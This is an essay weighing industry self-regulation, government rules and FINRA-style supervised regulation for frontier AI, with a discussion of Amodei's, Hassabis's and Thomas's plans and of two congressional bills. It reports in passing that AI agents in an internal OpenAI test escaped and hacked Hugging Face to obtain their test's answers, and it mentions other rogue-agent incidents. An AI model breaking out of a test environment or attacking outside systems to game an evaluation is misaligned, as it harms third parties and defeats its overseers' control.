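On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The group does not know of any such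 attack on itself. It wants an injunction and its legal costs but no damages, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*, so Hugging Face will get no compensation from the case even if the group wins. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

OpenAI did face other consequences. It paused a major part of its model training for two weeks, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. In September, after more incidents came to light, OpenAI again halted training of its newest models.

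These costs may well have exceeded any damages Hugging Face could have won, so it is too pessimistic to assume that developers respond only to what a court can make them pay. But much of the pressure was political. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reports that lawmakers and technology experts were pushing AI companies to slow down and strengthen their safeguards. Florida's attorney general also asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. President Trump, by contrast, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

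The pressure also came after the breach, a fairly small accident that OpenAI could still learn from. Weil notes that the same escape could have led to an attack on critical infrastructure, with more damage than any developer could pay for. Once the other safeguards had failed, the harm was limited only because the agents' sole goal was to get the answers to their test.

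## The case for letting industry experts lead

Whoever writes safety rules for frontier AI has to understand the risks, and supporters of industry leadership think that only the people who build the models do. In April 2023, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that a government response would be "clumsy" because very few officials understood the technology, as Fortune (2023) reported. In May he told NBC that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", according to Al-Sibai in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*. He thought companies could get the rules roughly right but nobody in government could.

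Schmidt wanted "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom, rather than leaving safety to competition (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*).

### What insiders know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning and made a general case for leaving decisions to the people closest to the facts. A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers have empty space. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly and does not fit into statistics, so a central board cannot make good use of it. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave the decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

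AI developers have a lot of this kind of knowledge. An engineer may know that a training run behaved oddly in its last week, or that a model passed a test only because it had seen similar questions before. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that some of this knowledge is tacit. People pick it up through experience and may never write it down, so a regulator could demand every document and still miss it. Thomas adds that inflexible hiring and salaries make it hard for governments to recruit people who could interpret the documents.

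But Hayek relied on prices to give the man on the spot information he could not observe himself. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know why. AI developers have no price that shows them how much harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders. A developer may therefore know best how to make its model safer without being the best judge of how safe it should be.

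Hayek's work also offers weak support for companies that want to write rules together, because he wanted many competitors to plan separately and equated handing planning to organised industries with monopoly. He did accept that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to decide on matters of scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. That concession could apply to measuring whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, which depends largely on scientific knowledge.

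*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) defends self-regulation by arguing, reasonably, that critics who show companies have bad incentives must also show that a government with less expertise, poorer information and slower reactions would do better. However, the paper finds self-regulation most effective when users can see an improvement and want it, and users are more likely to notice and want fewer hallucinations than less help with biological weapons. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a reply to Schmidt among others, compares AI with social media, where companies made their own rules and the public got invasions of privacy and misinformation.

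### Rules that come too early or too late

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. Thomas estimates that rules designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for the next major version, GPT-4. A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

While a technology is new, governments could still change its course but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. It can support industry leadership because, as Demos Helsinki notes, the people developing a technology may be the only ones who know its likely consequences early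 on.

Early rules can also target the dangers of the previous technology. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), regulation researcher Bronwyn Howell gives the example of laws that required a man with a flag to walk in front of early cars. Lawmakers feared speed because runaway horses had hurt people, but an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, so they were not ready for faster traffic when the flags disappeared.

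Such mistakes can lead to deaths. An essay in Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars could cause 15,500 extra deaths, because human drivers kill so many people. But the essay accepts that threats to human existence may need more control, so its argument is stronger for everyday AI products than for the worst risks of frontier models.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about 40 years of regulatory experience and concludes that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators began to clean up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they caught up because they understood the pollutants. Nuclear power is more complex, but it has relatively few plants, competent operators and several layers of protection. Risk management has been harder for technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities, and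 general-purpose AI fits that description. Frontier AI does resemble nuclear power in having few operators. However, catching up late is good enough only if the early damage is reversible.

Even if governments should not legislate early, it does not follow that companies should lead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also warns against early legislation, but it proposes that judges adapt existing law case by case. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want the government to build up its ability to regulate later. Collingridge himself wanted societies to keep their options open and make decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted to give people outside the established interests more say over technology and make experts less dogmatic.

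### Publishing a policy before it is ready

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky says he thinks technology companies should develop safety policies the way they often develop products, by releasing a basic version, finding out what is wrong with it and improving it. This would allow early action without writing mistakes into law.

His main example is the if-then commitment, a conditional promise found in many safety frameworks. Ideally, a company would first work out which weapons AI could help with, which attackers would benefit and by how much. But good answers may be impossible until a model that can give such help exists, and by then the danger may already be serious. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents that might damage a reactor's core. Karnofsky thinks AI risk management could take decades to become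 that mature, so he would rather have companies publish rough commitments now and keep revising them. Google DeepMind described its 2024 safety framework as exploratory and likely to change.

Karnofsky asks critics to be patient with policies that lack detail or a full justification. He suggests they look instead at how often companies revise their policies and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. He argues that policymakers should encourage this process without imposing detailed rules or waiting for the field to mature.

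This method depends on companies finding their mistakes in time. Users complain about an annoying chatbot fault within days, but if a safety policy overlooks a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, the first clear sign could be an attack. Rapid revision is therefore safest when tests or minor incidents expose the fault first. Rapid revision also lets a company weaken its policy as quickly as it could strengthen it. Anthropic, for example, dropped a guarantee about new releases because competitors were "blazing ahead".

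### Acting before outsiders do

Some supporters of self-regulation argue, more strategically, that if experts do not act first, outsiders will make the rules for them, and do it badly. Biologists had a similar concern in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits for genetic engineering. This argument depends only on legislation being likely and worse than what the industry would write for itself, not on companies being the best judges of safety.

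A 2026 essay in City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, draws on the work of the law professor Aram Gavoor to argue that industry experts should lead. It considers the political momentum for new regulation probably unstoppable, partly because of public opposition to data centres. It insists that no one in government can or should work out the rules, and urges AI companies to collaborate to protect their freedom to compete. It quotes Gavoor as saying that companies regulate themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention", and that effective self-regulation makes such intervention less likely.

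Gavoor's own proposal, in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), goes beyond voluntary promises. He expects self-regulatory organisations to become a main way of governing AI in the United States, because Congress is slow and divided and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. The strongest would write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish violators by withdrawing membership or certification. He sees antitrust law as the main legal limit, since rivals that agree on how to run their businesses may be colluding. The government could support the system by tying its purchases to these organisations' benchmarks, and Congress could later turn the rules into law and override conflicting state laws.

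A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how the threat of legislation could motivate companies. Suppose self-regulation costs the industry C, a new law would cost it L, and self-regulation cuts the chance of that law from p to q. Self-regulation pays if

C < (p − q)L

The threat of a law gives an industry a financial reason to regulate itself only if the threat is credible and depends on how the companies behave. If the law would cost the industry $10 billion and self-regulation cuts its chance from 50% to 20%, the industry avoids an expected cost of $3 billion, so spending $2 billion on self-regulation is worthwhile. But if the chance of a law was only 10% to begin with, removing the threat completely would save just $1 billion, and the same spending would not be worthwhile. Nor would it be if the law was equally likely whatever the industry did.

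The threat of a law covering the whole industry may still not persuade an individual company to cooperate. Suppose six equal companies share the $2 billion cost, and one dropping out raises the chance of a law from 20% to 25%. That company saves $333 million, while its share of the added expected cost is only $83 million. The other companies have the same incentive to leave, so either the industry needs a way to punish those that do, or the government needs a way to target them individually.

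The formula also has no term for public safety. Companies have as much reason to resist a sensible law that costs them $10 billion as a foolish one that costs the same, and their voluntary safety measures need only be enough to satisfy legislators. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* warns that self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by making companies appear accountable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses the related charge of "ethics washing", in which companies promote ethical principles to avoid regulation. Companies also have less reason to keep spending on these measures once the bill they helped defeat has failed.

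American stock exchanges regulated themselves under a more lasting threat of government intervention. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts that William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded "shotgun" behind the door. After self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the commission more power in 1975.

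The government weakness that City Journal cites also undercuts its argument, because companies have less to fear if Congress is too divided to legislate and agencies are too weak to enforce rules. Gavoor partly avoids this problem by proposing to offer companies government contracts and relief from conflicting state laws. As of December 2026, the states may be the more credible threat, since some have already passed laws.

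### Industry experts and independent experts

Schmidt ignores independent experts in claiming that nobody outside the industry can understand AI. A university virologist may know more about pathogens than a model's developers do, and an outside evaluator may have tested models from several companies. These experts may lack access to unreleased models and internal records, but companies can grant it and the law can require it. Tacit knowledge is harder to share. Thomas suggests lending company researchers to the committees that write audit rules.

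Companies' engineers know their own models best, which is a good reason to let companies choose the detailed safeguards for those models. It is a weaker reason to let companies decide what everyone must test for or which results count as a pass, because independent experts with enough access could do that work without a commercial stake.

Independent experts could also update AI tests quickly without company control, using a process like that of FINRA, the stockbrokers' body. FINRA can introduce minor rule changes immediately, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. Only the strategic argument is specifically about companies, because academics cannot offer to hold back a model they do not own.

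Independent experts also need protection from commercial pressure. Several recent proposals would license private organisations to check AI developers, but let each developer choose and pay its own checker. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that this gives the checkers a financial reason to be lenient. Mueller and Yoo (2026) favour voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups develop together in an open process. But companies can refuse to adopt voluntary standards. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that industry self-regulation cannot reach people who run or modify openly available models on their own computers.

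Neither kind of expert has special authority over the value judgments in AI policy. *Regulatory Markets*, which proposes licensed private regulators under government oversight, argues that many, if not most, of the choices in regulating AI are about values. Schmidt later moved towards a similar view. According to MeriTalk, in November 2023 he still thought AI was advancing faster than governments could understand it, but he supported global regulation through bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Confino (2024) reports in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* that by December 2024 he was saying "technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions".

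## The case for government leadership

Supporters of government leadership can accept that companies know their own models best. They argue that leadership also requires authority over every competitor, the power to demand records and stop a release, a way to act before an irreversible harm, and the right to decide how much risk the public should bear, none of which comes from expertise. Good behaviour by companies would weaken some of these separate arguments much more than others.

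### A rule that covers every competitor

A voluntary agreement covers only the companies that sign it, and they can leave. A law also covers rivals that refused to sign and start-ups founded later.

A safety law matters even when most companies are careful, because fear of one careless rival can lead them all to cut testing short. It would add little only if every developer were careful and knew the others were too.

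A national law still leaves gaps. Congress can regulate a foreign developer that does business in the United States, but it has little power over one that does no business there and publishes its model for anyone to download. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that safety rules would work better and burden companies less if countries coordinated them.

### Demanding records and stopping a release

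Companies that voluntarily open their records to outsiders can later stop. A government can demand documents, punish lies and order a company to withhold a model. In September 2026, ten members of the House of Representatives told House leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

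Their main example also shows that compulsory disclosure is limited by what companies know. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, so no law could have made it report the hack during that time. A reporting rule would need to come with a duty to monitor models closely enough to notice such incidents.

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market. Its export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the controls' legal basis and that a legal technology firm sued.

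Even if companies behaved well, the government would occasionally need these powers for honest disagreements, such as when a developer believes its model is safe and an outside evaluator does not. A private evaluator can publish its objection but cannot make the developer wait.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Lawsuits and fines usually come after the harm. That may be enough when money can repair the damage, but compensation cannot bring back people killed by an engineered disease. Developers also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone may have kept a copy.

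Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new model would bring its users $1 billion of benefits a month but has a 1% chance of a flaw that would cause a $500 billion disaster. Two months of testing would find the flaw. Waiting costs $2 billion, while releasing the model at once adds $5 billion of expected harm, so testing first is better. If the developer could instead withdraw the model after the first $50 billion of damage, the expected harm would fall to $500 million, and releasing the model and correcting mistakes later would be better.

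Delay can do irreversible harm too, since patients may die waiting for a treatment. Amodei wants binding rules for AI models, but worries that regulators will be too slow to review the drugs AI helps discover. Drugs now typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation. The risk of irreversible harm therefore justifies rules in advance only where the possible disaster is large compared with the harm that waiting would do.

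The risk of irreversible mistakes is a better argument for acting early than for putting the government in charge. A well-behaved company would test before release without a law. But even careful companies make mistakes, and a second opinion matters more when nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. An independent evaluator could give that opinion, but the government becomes necessary if the developer rejects it.

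Testing before release will not catch everything. Daniel Ho of Stanford University calls it important but "not enough", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He also wants developers to report harmful incidents after release, so that the government can learn how models behave in use.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone else

Suppose two experts agree that releasing an AI model would save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research, but would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. One expert would release it because the expected death toll, 1,000, is lower than the number of lives saved. The other thinks nobody should risk a million lives for that gain. Since they agree on every fact, neither more testing nor a better-qualified expert would settle the matter.

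AI developers currently decide how much risk to impose on people who never bought their products and cannot vote out their boards. An elected legislature has a better claim to make that decision, because many of the people who bear the risk can vote the legislators out. This argument applies even to honest and careful developers, since they would still be choosing a level of risk for everyone else.

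But a legitimate decision may not be a safer one. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chair of Google DeepMind supported slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". An elected government may accept more risk than the companies would. American voters would also be choosing for people in other countries, who have no say.

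Legislators may also adopt the industry's judgment. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law.

### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei, who runs one of the companies that binding rules would restrict, proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

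Amodei thinks such rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024. Developers suspected that models might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless tasks while missing the main risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policies. He writes that requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out.

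Statutes are slow to amend, so Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that focused on disclosure. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write more precise rules.

Amodei now considers the evidence strong enough to justify rules. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. That is a good reason for rules on cyberattacks. He writes only that serious risks from biological weapons and loss of control may follow soon, so his own warning against premature rules still partly applies to those risks.

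Anthropic (2026) published a detailed proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year.

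Each developer would run its own tests. Within six months of the law passing, it would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. To stop developers from picking lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The government might eventually do the evaluations itself.

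Anthropic is less definite about who could block a model, and offers options for legislators to combine. In its main option, the agency could act in any of these cases:

- The developer failed to complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

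The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic's proposal does not require a developer to get permission before each release, whereas an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. The proposal still goes further than the plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, whose evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

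Amodei does not think society can safely trust either governments or companies with full control of powerful AI. To stop an administration from punishing a developer it dislikes, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court for any penalty and to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Developers could also get a quick court review. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. That would make political abuse harder, but the agency could not step in if the evaluator missed a danger and the paperwork was in order, even if the agency's own scientists had found it.

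### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. The bills differ from Anthropic's proposal, and from each other, on who tests models and what happens when a model looks dangerous.

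| | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, from developers with high AI revenue or spending | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger developers | Over 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's size |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Weapons, serious crimes by AI acting alone, and loss of control, above a set level of harm | Loss of control, deception, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs |
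| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer and, for the biggest, a licensed private verifier | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Who can block a model | An agency, directly or through a court | The commerce secretary, by temporary order | Nobody, if the developer has cooperated |
| Limits on abuse | A fixed list of violations, equal treatment, court review | Written findings, expiry dates, hearings, court review | Congress must approve any change in which models count; the programme ends after seven years |
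| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong | No new state duties on the same subjects | No override |

The FRONTIER Act would place different duties on competing developers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Only those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Developers would have to hire a verifier once they reached $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a start-up that spent heavily but had no sales would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's proposal would cover that start-up, since high spending alone is enough.

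The new under secretary of commerce in charge of the FRONTIER Act could raise its thresholds but not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The bill also sets a rule for acceptable risk, under which a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple count of lives, the model that divided the two experts would pass. But each verifier would propose its own methods for weighing benefits against risk, subject to the under secretary's approval, so private organisations would still make some of the value judgments. In an earlier draft, a government testing centre would have set the acceptable level of risk with advice from security agencies and outside experts,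 according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, even though developers hire them. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds,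 which would make it harder to repeat the export controls of June 2026.

These powers come late because they require a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer would probably have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face as a loss of control, but the secretary could halt the model only if it threatened this much greater harm. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

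Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, AI developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that refused could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it did badly in the tests, because the bill sets no pass mark. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and no direct regulatory power, though it expects the programme to grow into regulation.

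Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. That resembles Amodei's earlier strategy of gathering evidence first, except that the government would gather it. Some of the bill's definitions would need work before Congress based rules on them. For example, "loss of control" includes any case of an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

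Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Trahan began rewriting it. Her office released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the full text was not yet out. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

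Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their bill in September, a year after introducing it. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By the end of that month, Hawley was also promoting another bill, which would make companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

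Other senators were discussing a law that would require developers to take reasonable precautions and would allow government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the idea as unlikely to succeed because Trump had said existing powers were adequate.

### Campaigners and public opinion

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further.

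The FRONTIER Act only partly meets these demands. The government would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, but it would not set a technical standard that models must meet. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties, a restriction that Trahan's revision would change.

The signatories rely mainly on the companies' record, arguing that the companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. A company could answer that charge by behaving better, but that would not answer the argument about legitimacy. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also rejects leaving safety to the industry. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) stresses the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

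Polls suggest that most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% said it had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports these figures but not the exact question or the sample size. "Regulating AI" could mean protecting jobs or children as well as preventing catastrophes.

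In an NBC exit poll at the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. That result is hard to interpret, because a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on who should test frontier models.

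## Industry rule-making under government supervision

Under supervised self-regulation, the industry drafts AI safety rules and the government has the final say. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and some members of the Trump administration settled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, as the model for it.

### How FINRA works

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has some choice of rules, because it can choose its stock exchange. But a brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it can't leave over a rule it dislikes and stay in business. Thomas considers compulsory membership the most important feature to copy for AI, because it would stop developers from undercutting one another on safety.

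FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and how firms supervise their staff. Minor changes can take effect at once, but a major revision needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and investigates complaints. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

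The SEC's control also has a constitutional purpose, because American law limits how far Congress can give public power to a private body. For the same reason, Thomas would give a government agency final authority over an AI body's rules and penalties.

### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. In 1994, when Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, two economists showed that for many leading shares the dealers almost never used the odd eighths, such as 1/8 and 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, which is a cost to investors, at 25 cents or more per share when it could have been 12.5 cents. After the resulting scandal, the SEC required the association to have a more diverse board, with seats reserved for the public.

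Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in 2008, and FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers. Madoff sent clients records of trades that had never happened and paid those who withdrew money with other clients' deposits. Thomas thinks a fraud would be harder to hide among a dozen AI developers than among thousands of brokers. But Madoff was well known, having once chaired Nasdaq, and the SEC had received repeated warnings about him. FINRA said in its defence that it had no authority over his investment-advice business, where the fraud took place. An AI body that reviewed only models about to be released would likewise not cover internal tests, such as the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

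Critics also consider FINRA too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. Some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of a few million dollars than to follow the rules. For example, if compliance would cost a firm $10 million a year and FINRA fines it $5 million every other year, breaking the rules saves it $7.5 million a year. Suspending an AI model would be a much stronger deterrent than a fine of that size, because a developer earning $1 billion a month from the model would lose that income until the suspension ended.

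FINRA doesn't always use its powers. It can label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors, but it gave no firm that label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. The SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives several times and, according to Thomas, has always concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its weaknesses, although the SEC helps to run the system it was judging.

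### Hassabis's standards body

The best-known plan for an AI version of FINRA is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. A new standards body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they built a frontier model. The plan would cover foreign and openly available models on the same terms as any other.

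At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also check whether the model tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

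Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to ensure a frontier model passed them before deploying it in the United States. Hassabis says this could happen quickly, but he gives no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary participation, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory review.

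The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and have to compete for skilled staff. In his essay, Hassabis promises board seats for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* adds that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, which would also include industry and government members.

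The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded warmly. So did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence for AI but preferred this approach to direct government regulation.

### A model that fails its biology test

Suppose a company has built a model that counts as frontier and plans to release it in 30 days. The company gives the standards body access. In the second week, the testers get the model to correct mistakes in a procedure for making a dangerous virus, so the model fails. The company trains it to refuse such requests and adds a filter. In the fourth week, the testers try 200 new ways of asking, and 10 of them work, but the pass mark allows only two.

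While the scheme is voluntary, the company can release the model on schedule anyway. It might wait, because customers or the government could hear about the result, but Hassabis does not say whether the body would publish it. A company that expected to fail could also decline to submit its model.

Under the compulsory scheme, the company cannot deploy the model in the United States. It can improve the filter and try again, or release a less capable version. Hassabis does not describe how retests or appeals would work, or what would happen to a company that ignored the result. FINRA's procedures could fill some of these gaps.

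Even then, a model that failed the test could still be dangerous. The company could keep using it internally, since the rule applies to deployment. A filter would also be little use if the company published the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without it. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The United States could bar a Chinese company from selling a model there, but could not easily stop Americans from downloading one the company had published abroad.

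### Who could stop the release

Three other plans from 2026 would treat the same model differently. Thomas's plan, published in Lawfare in April, is the closest to FINRA. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-backed "frontier AI regulatory organization" under a federal agency. Under OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the testing, so the plan is not self-regulation, but developers would still decide whether to release their models.

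| Plan | Who must take part | Who tests the model | Who can block its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Nobody | The standards body, with federal agencies | Nobody |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | Anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | The standards body, with federal agencies | The standards body, by failing the model |
| Thomas | Developers above set levels, such as computing power and revenue | The developer, under the industry body's rules, possibly with outside auditors | The industry body, with an agency able to sue if it does nothing |
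| Google | Developers of frontier models | The developer, with independent auditors later | Nobody, explicitly |
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI | Nobody |

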